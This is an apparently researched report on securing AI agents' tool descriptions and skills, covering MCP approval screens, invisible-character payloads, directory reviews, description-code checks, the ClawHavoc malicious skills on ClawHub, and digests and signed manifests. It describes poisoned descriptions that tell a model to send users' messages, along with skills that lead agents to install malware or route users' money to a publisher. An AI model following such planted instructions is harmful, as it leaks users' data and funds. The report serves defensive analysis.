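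Some projects do sign. Bernstein, for example, puts its card into canonical form, signs it with a stored key and attaches the signature.

Lumar's *A2A agent card* documents a tool that checks cards for errors. The tool accepts unsigned cards but flags malformed signatures. It also warns providers whose signing key matches a test key printed in internet standards. The standards also print the private halves of those keys, so anyone could use them to sign an altered card.

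## Reviewing tool descriptions: approval screens, app directories and generated descriptions

The weather company uses its signed description to ask the model for the user's messages. The description passes every check covered so far, so a person or program has to read it to catch the problem. The reader might be the user at an approval screen, the company that runs an app directory, or a program that compares the description with the tool's code.

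### What an approval screen can miss

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (July 2026), Rashidi tested how much of a malicious server's text a user could see before approving it. The server used eight attack techniques across five places where a server can supply text: descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages, and definitions that change after approval. A test client connected to it over the real protocol and recorded, for each technique, whether the text reached the material that goes into the model's context, whether it passed a keyword filter, and whether it was missing from a simulated approval view.

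All eight techniques reached the model's context. Four passed the filter, and one was invisible in the approval view.

| Technique | Keyword filter | Approval view |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction in a description | Caught | Visible |
| Description that changes how the model uses a different tool | Caught | Visible |
| Instruction in invisible characters | Missed | Invisible |
| Request for credentials in a schema's field description | Missed | Visible |
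| Unsafe default value in a schema | Missed | Visible |
| Name copied from a trusted tool | Missed | Visible |
| False instruction in an error message | Caught | Counted as visible |
| Description changed after approval | Caught | Counted as visible |

The filter flags a text only if it contains both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a word for passwords. It raised no false alarms on 25 ordinary descriptions, though these were written for the test and not taken from real servers. The filter missed the schema attacks because they read like configuration notes, and the copied name because it contains no instruction.

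The invisible technique uses Unicode characters that most software doesn't display. A model can still receive them as input, so the user sees a short, harmless description while the model receives a longer one. A signature wouldn't help, because it would cover the hidden characters too.

"One in eight" makes approval screens look better than they are, because the last two rows shouldn't really count as visible. An error message arrives after the user has approved the tool and the model has called it, so no approval screen would show it. Users could read the changed description only if the client displayed it, which the protocol doesn't require. The simulated view also showed the full text, while many real dialogs hide descriptions altogether.

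None of the eight techniques triggered a new approval, but only one of them changes a definition after approval. The result therefore rests on a single case, and it follows directly from what the specification leaves out.

Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building servers and got the same pattern with each. The paper reports 32 matching outcomes, but testing eight techniques on three libraries gives only 24. Two of the libraries are the low-level and high-level parts of the official SDK, and the third is a separate project. The matching results are good evidence that no single library caused the problem, but they aren't surprising, because a library mostly transmits the text the server's developer wrote.

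The study shows which text a careful person could have seen on a screen that displayed everything. It involved no human reviewers, language models or commercial client, so it does not show how many people would have noticed the text or how many models would have followed it.

### An approval view that matches the bytes

Rashidi proposes an approval view that is faithful to the bytes the model receives. The client would check every character in the exact string it is about to put into the context. If the screen can't draw a character, the client would either show a visible placeholder or refuse the definition until someone has cleaned it up. Web browsers already use such placeholders, drawing an empty box for characters missing from their fonts.

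A placeholder shows that a character is present but not which one, and most people wouldn't know how to interpret a row of boxes. Refusing the definition is safer. Some invisible characters are used in joined emoji and Persian spelling, so refusing them all would block some legitimate descriptions. A client could allow those characters and refuse the rest. If it removes characters instead, it must also give the model the cleaned text, or the approval screen and the model's context will differ again.

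A client that pins definitions will detect invisible characters that a server adds later, because the digest covers them. But if the client then shows the old and new descriptions side by side, they will look identical, and the user will probably assume the warning is a false alarm and approve the change.

A faithful view also has to include the schema, because the model reads field descriptions and default values too. One test technique set a default that switched off a program's safety restrictions. Rashidi argues that an agent should never accept a dangerous default without asking the user about that specific value. To guard against copied names, the study recommends identifying each tool by its server as well as its name, so that a new server can't take over calls meant for a built-in tool.

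This makes the approval screen longer. A user who already skims a one-line description won't read four fields and their defaults for each of ten tools, so the faithful view is probably most useful to an administrator or a directory that approves tools for many people.

### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI reviews third-party tools before listing them for users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. It used to call these tools apps and now calls them plugins.

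Under the earlier rules, OpenAI froze tool definitions by taking a snapshot of the server's tools/list response when the developer submitted the app, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. Tool calls still went to the live server. To reword a description, a developer had to submit a new version, and according to a reply in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*, each submission started a new review.

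OpenAI has since relaxed this. The rules in force in November 2026, set out in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, still require a full review before a plugin with an MCP server is first published. The developer verifies their identity, proves control of the server's domain and lets OpenAI scan the tools. They also supply a test account, a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day, and many changes no longer need a submission:

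| Change after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| New wording that passes the automated checks | Goes live automatically, if OpenAI considers the update eligible |
| New wording that the checks flag | OpenAI holds it, and users keep the approved version |
| New tool | Stays unavailable until approved |
| Removed tool | Disappears after a scan |
| Listing text or bundled skills | The developer uploads a new package, which has its own checks and review |

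So tool names and descriptions are now frozen at the last version that passed OpenAI's checks, rather than the version a person reviewed. This still protects users against the simplest post-approval change, because a server can't send new text into a conversation until the text passes the scan.

The process is weakest against harmful wording that the automated checks don't recognise. Under the old rules, a reviewer had the chance to read it, but now it can go live without anyone at OpenAI seeing it. Developers can also request a scan at any time and read the findings. This helps them fix honest mistakes, but an attacker could use the scans to reword a malicious description until it passes. OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often the checks miss something or raise a false alarm.

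A developer who disagrees with a finding can appeal to the review team, but automatic updates stop during the appeal. OpenAI says that correcting the text and rescanning is usually faster when the finding is valid. Until a held update goes live, the server has to keep working with the old schema, because models will still call the tool as the approved definition describes.

### Microsoft's registry for Windows

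Microsoft was stricter about changes. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced five requirements for servers in a new Windows registry, one of which was that a server could not change its tool definitions at runtime. Developers would also have to sign their code, give the package a verifiable identity, declare the privileges it needs and have its interfaces tested for security. Microsoft warned that the list might change and that an early private preview might not enforce all of it.

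The registry entered public preview in November 2025, at the Ignite conference that Thurrott's *Ignite 2025* covers. Microsoft's developer documentation still labels it pre-release software, so these are the rules of a preview.

In the preview, the developer puts a copy of the server's expected replies, including the complete tool list, into a file called the manifest. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the server's actual replies to match this copy exactly. The server must not change its set of tools or their descriptions or schemas while running. If the replies differ from the manifest, the server no longer runs in the default mode. The manifest also lets an application see which tools a server offers without starting the server.

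For production releases, Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* also requires a certificate from an authority in Microsoft's trusted programme. The combination would have stopped the fact-of-the-day server, which supplied a different description on a later start. The comparison works like a pin, except that the publisher chooses the reference text. A publisher could therefore still write the harmful text into the original manifest or sign an update that contains it.

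Windows then tries to limit the damage by running servers that meet the requirements in a separate session under their own account, without access to the user's files unless the user agrees. But that permission applies to the whole application that uses the servers, so if a user lets one server read their documents, every other server used by the same application can read them too. Servers running this way can also use the internet, so a poisoned weather tool could still send out whatever the model put in its location field.

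Servers packaged in the simpler bundle format can't run in this separate session, and Windows doesn't make them available by default. Developers can turn on a setting that allows these servers for testing, with fewer protections.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Neither company's rules establish that a description is true. If a tool's source code is available, a program can compare the description with the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers.

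The checker first finds the function that runs when the model calls a tool. It collects the code of that function and any helper functions up to three calls deep, and notes sensitive operations such as web requests. It then asks a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the checker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

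On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the checker found only 47% of the mismatches when it used the first question alone, because the model tended to accept any description that wasn't plainly wrong. With the second question alone, it found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were false alarms. With both questions and the third prompt to settle disagreements, it found 97%, and 4% of the tools it flagged were false alarms.

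That 97% is probably too high for ordinary use. The checker had flagged half of the labelled tools, but it flagged only about one in nine in the full data set. Of the 200 labelled tools it had passed, five had mismatches. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and found roughly 83%. This estimate rests on only five errors, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

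The checker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had both a description and code to compare. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Flagged tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

The most common fault, in 35% of cases, was a description that promised more than the code could do. About a quarter of the cases were undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues give several examples:

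- A trading tool's description promised that the user would have to confirm each order, but the code submitted orders immediately.
- A tool that claimed to convert PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.
- A tool that claimed only to repeat a message also returned a secret key from the server's settings.
- A tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates.

Most of these are probably mistakes or outdated text. A directory that rejected every server with a flagged tool would remove about a third of the servers in this study, and most of their developers would have done nothing malicious. A more workable rule would block tools with undeclared uploads or missing safeguards and ask developers to correct the rest.

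Existing security scanners weren't designed to detect such mismatches and miss most of them. On the 197 labelled tools with a genuine mismatch, Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50, the code analyser Bandit flagged 34, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. The closest earlier method, MCPDiff, comes from a study of 10,240 servers. Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, and their version found 90 of the 197.

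A consistency check can also pass a poisoned description. The weather company's description contains an instruction to put the user's messages in the location field, and the code sends the contents of that field to the company. The description matches the code, so the check passes, even though a model that follows the instruction will disclose the user's messages.

### Writing a new description from the code

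An alternative is to discard the publisher's description and write a replacement from the tool's source code, as *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does in three stages.

The first stage isolates the code that belongs to one tool. It starts at the tool's main function, follows every call from there, and asks a language model to remove branches that the tool can never reach. For example, one spreadsheet server has a shared charting function with a custom-styles option that the chart tool never uses. Before this clean-up, even a capable model wrote that the tool supported custom styles.

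In the second stage, a model writes a description consisting of a summary, a list of functions and an account of the inputs. The publisher could try to influence the description through the code, so the system first deletes all comments, shortens names longer than 20 characters and removes promotional words from the names that remain.

In the third stage, the system turns each testable statement in the draft into a small task, has an agent carry it out with the tool, and uses another model to judge from the logs whether the statement was true. According to one draft, a tool would add a missing equals sign to a spreadsheet formula. The test produced an error, and the system corrected the description.

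The replacements worked at least as well as the originals. On 208 tasks involving 52 tools from 12 servers, an agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with the publishers' descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The 4.3% improvement given in the paper is relative; the difference is 3.6 percentage points. The originals were easy to improve on, since seven of the 52 tools didn't explain their inputs at all. With Gemini 3 Flash, a description cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to produce.

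Ye and colleagues also tested seven publicly known poisoned tools, including versions of the addition and fact-of-the-day tools. None of the harmful instructions or persuasive phrases appeared in the generated descriptions. The weather company's sentence would disappear too, because it is only in the original description, not in the code.

Attackers can still choose the names in their code. In another test, a model playing the attacker renamed functions and variables over 15 rounds to make a tool sound better than an identical competitor. The agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An attacker could publish just the version that scored 67.4%, so the lack of an upward trend is less reassuring than Ye and colleagues suggest. That peak may be partly luck, though, because the test had only 12 tools.

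The descriptions were also less informative about safety than about features. When the researchers let the agent choose between a tool and a version with its security checks removed, it picked the weaker version 41.6% of the time. When the weaker version lacked a feature instead, the agent picked it 18.8% of the time.

The system assumes the code itself isn't malicious and leaves that check to malware scanners. The PDF example shows why this is a large assumption. A generated description might mention the upload, but the third stage discards statements it can't test by running the tool. It could discard the statement about the upload if the upload leaves no trace in the tool's output.

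Generated descriptions also need the protections from the earlier sections. Somebody has to use provenance to confirm that the code the system read is the code that will run. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the new text, so whoever generates it has to sign it or be trusted by the client. Since a model may word the description differently each time, the client should generate it once for each version of the code and pin the result.

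### Subtle wording and closed servers

Some descriptions are hard to judge even after reading every word. Ye and colleagues describe two real servers that look up programming documentation. One described its own results as the "highest quality" and urged models to use it for any task involving code. An agent sometimes chose it even when the user had asked for the other server by name. The description contained no hidden characters or requests for private data, and its publisher would have been willing to sign it. OpenAI requires plugin names and descriptions to be "clear, accurate, and straightforward", which gives reviewers grounds to object, but they still have to decide whether a description is advertising or manipulation.

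That judgement is still needed with automated scanning. Shaikh and Montaruli, whose scanner rejected fewer than half of their attack scenarios, recommend combining scanning with human approval of every new or changed description. As with pinning, the main drawback is the number of approvals required.

Remote servers are the hardest case because outsiders usually can't see their code. Ye and colleagues exclude them entirely, and had to drop eight of 20 randomly sampled servers that were remote or required a paid account. Without the code, a reviewer can only send requests and examine the replies. That works for honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator can often tell when a review is taking place. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, sign in with a test account that the developer created, so the server could behave well for that account and differently for everyone else.

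An organisation that needs a closed server therefore has to decide whether to trust its operator. Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping a list of approved publishers and servers and blocking the rest. The organisation can also restrict what its agents can send, so that a weather tool, for example, receives a city but cannot obtain the user's messages.

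## Malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace

Anyone can read a skill's SKILL.md file before installing it, whereas outsiders usually can't see a remote server's code. In early 2026, attackers still published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for users of OpenClaw. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, edit files and send requests over the internet.

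### How an agent loads a skill

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps by which an agent loads and uses a skill. At the start of a session, the agent reads only the header of each SKILL.md file. When a user's request matches a skill's description, the agent loads the rest of the file into its context. It then follows the instructions and runs any scripts they call for.

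A skill without scripts can still do harm because the agent has its own tools. If the skill contains instructions to read a private file and send the contents somewhere, the agent can write and run the necessary commands itself. The user may also follow harmful setup steps in the skill by hand.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi Security researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his OpenClaw assistant. He found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February (Koi Security, 2026).

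The attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish a skill. The Chinese security company Antiy traced the first malicious skill to 27 January. According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January, 354 of them from one account.

The skills imitated tools people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 29 with names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line program. Many had 500 to 700 lines of polished documentation, which Antiy CERT suspects an AI wrote. In a section on prerequisites, the attackers claimed that the skill wouldn't work until the user installed a helper program. On Windows, this program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, the steps installed Atomic macOS Stealer, commercial malware that collects passwords,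 browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Accounts differ on who was supposed to follow these steps. Koi Security and Antiy CERT describe users downloading the program or pasting a command themselves, while Guo and colleagues describe an agent doing it for them. The same text could work either way, because one agent might run the steps and a more cautious one might pass them on to the user as setup instructions. Making models more resistant would therefore have prevented only some of the infections.

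### Harm in the text and harm in the code

Of the 341 malicious skills Koi identified, 338 used their text to get somebody to download malware from elsewhere. These were the 335 ClawHavoc skills and three others with a fake login tool. The remaining three contained harmful code. Two hid a backdoor in a working search tool for prediction markets, and one posed as a weather assistant and sent the file containing the user's AI service keys to an outside address.

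Antivirus engines can miss malicious skills that contain little code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill from the most prolific account. None of the roughly seventy antivirus engines that VirusTotal uses flagged the skill, because the package contained almost no code. VirusTotal also ran the skill's instructions through a language model, which flagged that they required the user to download and run an unknown program.

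Some skills do harm through text alone, without malware. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that gave financial advice and told the agent to always use the publisher's affiliate links. Another directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet so he could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

It is unclear how many malicious skills use prompt injection. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found it nearly absent, but *SoK* (2026) reports it in 91% of malicious skills. The difference probably comes from how each paper defines prompt injection. In Guo and colleagues' sample, 86.3% of the skills used a fake prerequisite. They present one such skill as an example of prompt injection but evidently classify most of the others as something else.

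### Why the published counts differ

The best-known totals measure different things:

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 1 February | Skills on ClawHub at the time | 341 | 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Packages that had ever been on ClawHub, including deleted ones | 1,184 | Not stated |
| Koi Security, update | 16 February | Malicious skills found since the audit began | 824 | Over 10,700 (at most 7.7%) |

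Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 malicious skills is higher than Koi's later total, probably because Antiy searched ClawHub's history and found skills that Koi could not have scanned. Antiy may also have counted several versions of one skill as separate packages. Antiy reported that 3,498 skills remained on ClawHub after the removals, but dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would not give the malicious share of the marketplace, because most of the 1,184 had already been removed.

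Later papers often mix up these figures. *SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 as roughly 20% of listed skills, while *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, gives the same percentage for "over 800" skills. These figures would imply marketplaces of about 5,900 and 4,000 skills, but Koi scanned more than 10,700. *ASTELD* (2026) credits Koi's count of 824 to Bitdefender.

Other surveys found very different rates. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the marketplace's first weeks, according to Unit 42. Guo and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 1.9%. Much higher figures, such as the 36.8% that *SoK* cites from Snyk, include skills with any security flaw. Most of those flaws are probably careless programming mistakes, such as a password left in the code.

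Even the careful percentages depend heavily on two accounts, which uploaded 90% of the packages in Antiy CERT's count and 81% of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected. Without them, the early estimates would have been far lower. The figures are good evidence that one person could easily flood ClawHub, but they don't reliably indicate how many publishers are malicious.

### The checks ClawHub added

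By 3 February, an advisory on GitHub stated that the malicious skills had been removed by hand, but two days later Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one account still available. ClawHub had recorded 14,285 downloads of these packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills rank higher, so the number of victims may be much smaller.

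OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a button for reporting skills. If three different users report a skill, ClawHub hides it automatically. This is quick, but one person with three accounts could presumably hide a competitor's skill.

OpenClaw added malware scanning within days, as Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub bundles each new skill into a single file, computes its SHA-256 digest and checks VirusTotal for an existing result. If there is none, ClawHub uploads the bundle, and a Gemini model reads the instructions and any scripts. ClawHub approves skills the model considers benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned at the time that harmful instructions in plain language wouldn't match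 any virus signature.

ClawHub then added its own language-model review, ClawScan, which considers the scanners' results, the publisher's details and the skill's declared requirements. In one verdict from March, ClawHub (2026) labelled a security-audit skill suspicious because its instructions told the agent to download and run scripts that the listing didn't mention. The ClawHavoc skills worked the same way, but many legitimate skills also need extra software, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that a skill is malicious.

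The rules for publishers are also stricter now. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide a publisher's existing skills, hold new ones for review, ban the account and revoke its upload tokens. Publishers can appeal.

### What later audits found

The largest audit, *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), covers the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. It compares ClawScan's verdicts with the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, SkillSpector (an NVIDIA tool that assesses what the instructions would let an agent do), and a program that searches for risky patterns in code and text. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own products.

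ClawScan classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern search | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

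The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged only 468. Koc and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scanners examining different things, which fits the finding that VirusTotal flagged malicious skills at a high rate and SkillSpector did the same for suspicious ones. A marketplace that relied on SkillSpector alone would have missed 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged about a third of the clean ones.

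The study can't show how often ClawScan is wrong, because the released data includes no human labels. A language model, in nearly all cases GPT-5.5, produced the verdicts. Koc and colleagues also caution against treating the 0.3% as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. Some of the 206 may not be dangerous to the person who installs them. One openly helps users get past websites' protections against bots. ClawHub can reasonably prohibit such a skill, but it isn't malware in the ordinary sense. ClawScan also marked a television remote control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because its listing didn't fully disclose how it could receive commands.

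Guo and colleagues measured detectors' error rates using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones from ClawHub that they treated as harmless. A language model generated most of the malicious skills (3,214), and the researchers kept only those that passed a sandbox test. Of twelve detector set-ups designed for or applied to skills, the best reached an F1 score of 88.6%, a measure that falls when a detector misses malicious skills or flags harmless ones. The strongest detector caught 98.4% of the skills with harmful code but did much worse on harmful instructions. Some tools built for other purposes were unusable here, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

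The results also depended on which malicious skills the researchers used. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the whole collection but at the top on the 703 real skills alone, where its detection rate was up to 66 percentage points higher. Those skills came mostly from ClawHavoc, a campaign that antivirus companies already knew about. A scanner that detects ClawHavoc well may do badly on the next campaign.

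Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) concluded in April that ClawHub's checks could stop attacks like ClawHavoc. However, Unit 42 found five malicious skills still available in mid-May, including two that used the same sort of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not state how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a failure rate for the checks from its findings.

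### Which controls fit this case

Signing was only a proposal at ClawHub when Koc and colleagues took their snapshot. Publisher signatures would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own skills, and the signatures would have identified accounts that ClawHub already displayed. Signing could have helped with the 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own program, but only if users' software had required ClawHub's key for that program.

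Checking a publisher's legal identity would do more than a signature from an anonymous account, because it would make it harder for a banned person to return. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that without such a check, nothing distinguished the twelve accounts in Antiy CERT's count from those of honest newcomers. But many volunteers would be reluctant to provide identity documents to share a text file.

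The minimum account age delayed the attackers by a week at most. A longer wait would mainly inconvenience new developers, since an attacker can register accounts in advance or steal old ones. A limit on uploads would have been more useful. With a limit of five skills a day for each new account, the seven accounts active on 31 January could have published at most 35 skills that day instead of 386.

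Reviewing the text before publication would probably have caught most of the campaign. A reviewer might well ask why a tool that summarises videos needs an unknown program from a stranger's account. Because the skills were nearly identical, ClawHub could then have searched for the same wording in others. But the number of skills makes manual review difficult. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on major platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Spending five minutes on each of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan marked suspicious would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year for one full-time reviewer.

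A reviewer also has to examine whatever the skill links to. Unit 42 notes that some early skills sent people to a page on a text-sharing site, which let the attackers replace the malware without editing the skill. The skill's digest doesn't change when this happens, just as a schema's digest doesn't change when an outside document it refers to is edited, and a daily scan reads the same text. ClawHub could prevent much of this by requiring skills to name the exact version and digest of any program they need, though that would exclude legitimate skills that install a program's latest release.

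Fast removal matters because no review catches everything. Koi disclosed the campaign a day after the mass uploads began, and immediately removing the two largest accounts' skills would have eliminated most of it. But deleting a listing doesn't affect copies people have already installed. Koi's free tool Clawdex checks installed skills against a list of known malicious ones, and OpenClaw could do the same each time it starts.

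Deleting the skill was not enough for users who had already run the malware, because some of the skills that posed as automatic updaters also scheduled a recurring task on the computer that kept running after the skill was gone. Antiy CERT therefore advised users to remove the skills and replace every password and access key that OpenClaw could reach.

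## File digests and signed manifests for skills

Users download a ClawHub skill as a folder. Since 2026, an MCP server can also deliver skills over the same connection as its tools, which lets the server's operator rewrite a skill as easily as a tool description. MCP's Skills Extension, SEP-2640, supplies a digest for each file in a skill. Other projects sign the whole folder or attach a signed statement of what the skill may do.

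### How a server delivers a skill

SEP-2640 became final on 13 September 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol charter for the group that maintains it. It is optional for servers and clients, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described client support as still early in October. Arcade, a company that runs MCP gateways, explained the draft as it stood shortly before the merge, so some details may differ in the final version. In that draft, delivery works as follows:

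1. The server declares that it supports the extension.
2. The client sends a skills/list request. For each skill, the server returns an address, the header of the SKILL.md file, a revision marker and a list of the skill's files.
3. Each entry in the file list gives the file's address, its SHA-256 digest and its size.
4. The client requests the files it needs one at a time, through a method that MCP already had for reading documents.
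5. The client can hash each file and compare the result with the listed digest before it saves anything.

An earlier draft put the catalogue in an index file at skill://index.json, which the Agentic AI Foundation described. The later draft replaced this file with the skills/list request.

The digests cover each file's raw bytes, according to the documentation of mcp-use, a library for building MCP software. They therefore don't require an agreed canonical form, unlike digests of tool definitions. But if a program changes a text file's line endings in transit, the digest will no longer match, even though the words are the same.

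The listed sizes let a client refuse a huge file before downloading it. A Go library that followed the earlier draft, documented on pkg.go.dev, sets its own limit of 10 MiB per file so that a server can't exhaust the client's memory. The later draft allows at most 512 files and 16 MB per skill.

When a server generates a skill on request, for example to tailor it to a customer's subscription, it marks the files as dynamic instead of listing their digests. A dishonest operator could mark any skill as dynamic to avoid the digest comparison, so a cautious client could refuse dynamic skills from servers it doesn't already trust.

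Also, some clients probably won't compare the digests. The working group's charter excludes requirements for specific client behaviour from the group's scope, so each application's developers will probably decide whether to make the comparison. The agent program fast-agent already refuses any file whose digest doesn't match.

### Why the server's own digest proves so little

Suppose a company's MCP server offers a skill for creating purchase orders, like the one in a sample reply from the software company Manufact. The skill includes a file with the rules for approving purchases. The server lists digest d₁ for that file and then sends the file's text, T₁. The client computes H(T₁), gets d₁, and accepts the file.

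The operator then rewrites the rules as a new text, T₂, which lets the agent approve large orders from one supplier without asking anyone. The operator's software computes d₂ = H(T₂), lists d₂ in place of d₁, and sends T₂. The client computes H(T₂), gets d₂, and again accepts the file. An intruder who controls the server can do the same.

The listed digest still detects accidental changes and changes made by someone who can alter the files but not the list. Clients can detect a change by the operator only if they keep the digests from the version the user approved.

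| Event | Digest in the server's current list | Digest stored at approval |
|---|---|---|
| The connection drops partway through a file | Catches it | Catches it |
| The server updates a file after sending the list | Catches it | Catches it |
| A cache serves an altered file with the original list | Catches it | Catches it |
| The operator rewrites a file and lists its new digest | Misses it | Catches it |
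| The skill was harmful when the user approved it | Misses it | Misses it |

A client that stores digests should also store the complete file list, so that it notices new files. It shouldn't rely on the revision marker to detect changes, since the operator chooses the marker's value.

A digest obtained independently can expose a dishonest server even on the first download. *ADR-061*, a design record for an extension to the web publishing system TYPO3, considers public-key signatures for skills but adopts an expected fingerprint, a single SHA-256 digest for all the skills from a source, computed from their identifiers and the checksums of their text. If an administrator gets the fingerprint from a colleague who reviewed the skills, the source can't add or reword a skill without causing a mismatch. If the administrator copies it from the source itself, the fingerprint proves no more than the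 MCP server's list does.

The draft of SEP-2640 treats skill content as untrusted input even when the digests match. Commands in a skill's header don't run unless the user approves them for that skill, a skill can't override the user's policies, and applications should show which server each skill came from. But an ordinary sentence in the body of SKILL.md can still get the agent to run the same command with its own tools. Arcade therefore wants applications to check permissions at every tool call, regardless of which skill prompted it.

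OpenAI, which added support for the extension to its plugins on 26 August, avoids most silent changes in a different way. It copies a skill when the developer submits the plugin and gives users that copy, so later edits on the server don't reach them. Arcade rightly objects that this removes the extension's main attraction, immediate improvements for every connected agent. But a poisoned purchasing rule would reach every agent just as quickly, so the snapshot seems the better default for skills from outside companies. Its more serious drawback is that corrections to a dangerous mistake also have to wait for a new submission.

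### A manifest that states what a skill may do

A digest identifies a file but doesn't limit what an agent does after reading it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a signed manifest that connects a skill's identity to its permissions. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the software that implements the design.

In this scheme, a skill has three parts, written as (M, content, σ). M is the manifest, the content is usually SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to, and σ is a signature over both. Nobody can attach a generous manifest to different instructions without breaking the signature. The manifest has five required fields:

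| Field | What it records | Example for an expenses skill |
|---|---|---|
| Label | How sensitive the skill is, and who may use it | Internal, finance department |
| Capabilities | The actions the skill needs | Read the receipts folder, write to the reports folder |
| Signer | Which key signed the skill | The finance team's key |
| Version | A whole number that rises with each release | 7 |
| Verification | How thoroughly someone has checked the skill | Declared |

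The runtime, the software that loads skills and carries out the agent's actions, keeps a list of trusted signers. Each signer has a maximum sensitivity level, so the finance team's key might sign internal skills but not secret ones. Before it reads any outside input, the runtime checks the signature and the label, confirms that the signer may claim the stated verification level, and registers the capabilities. It rejects the skill if any check fails. Metere's definition of the list has no field for the highest verification level each signer may claim, so an implementer would have to add one.

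The version field prevents some downgrades. If the runtime has received version 7 of the expenses skill, it rejects version 6 even if the signature is valid, whereas ETDI's pseudocode would accept the older version with a warning. But, as with a pin, a new installation has nothing to compare version 6 with. The runtime also has to store version numbers between sessions, or an attacker could wait for a restart and then offer version 6.

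### Why Metere gives a signature so little weight

According to Metere, a signature shows only that a signer endorsed a skill at some point, not that the skill stays within its manifest. A runtime should therefore treat a correctly signed skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified its behaviour.

The alternative is to ask a person before every irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file on a remote server. Metere argues that busy people will soon approve everything, which makes the question worthless. The paper offers no measurements of this, but the approval counts for pinned tools suggest the worry is justified. Verification is meant to reduce the number of questions without abandoning them, and the scheme has four levels:

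| Level | What someone has established | When the runtime asks about an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer examined the skill and attests that it stays within its listed capabilities | Only outside the listed capabilities |
| Tested | The skill also passed a test with agents that try to cause damage | Only outside the listed capabilities |
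| Formal | A program produced a proof, which other software can check, that the skill stays within its capabilities | Only outside the listed capabilities |

The levels are fixed during a session. The agent can't raise a skill's level or edit its text without human approval, and any edited skill needs verifying again before the next session. Otherwise, the agent could load a verified skill and then rewrite it.

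The paper contradicts itself on actions outside a skill's listed capabilities. In one passage, the runtime refuses them outright, but the rules for each level let it ask a person. A developer who follows the paper will have to choose between the two, and refusing is safer for a skill that should never need the action.

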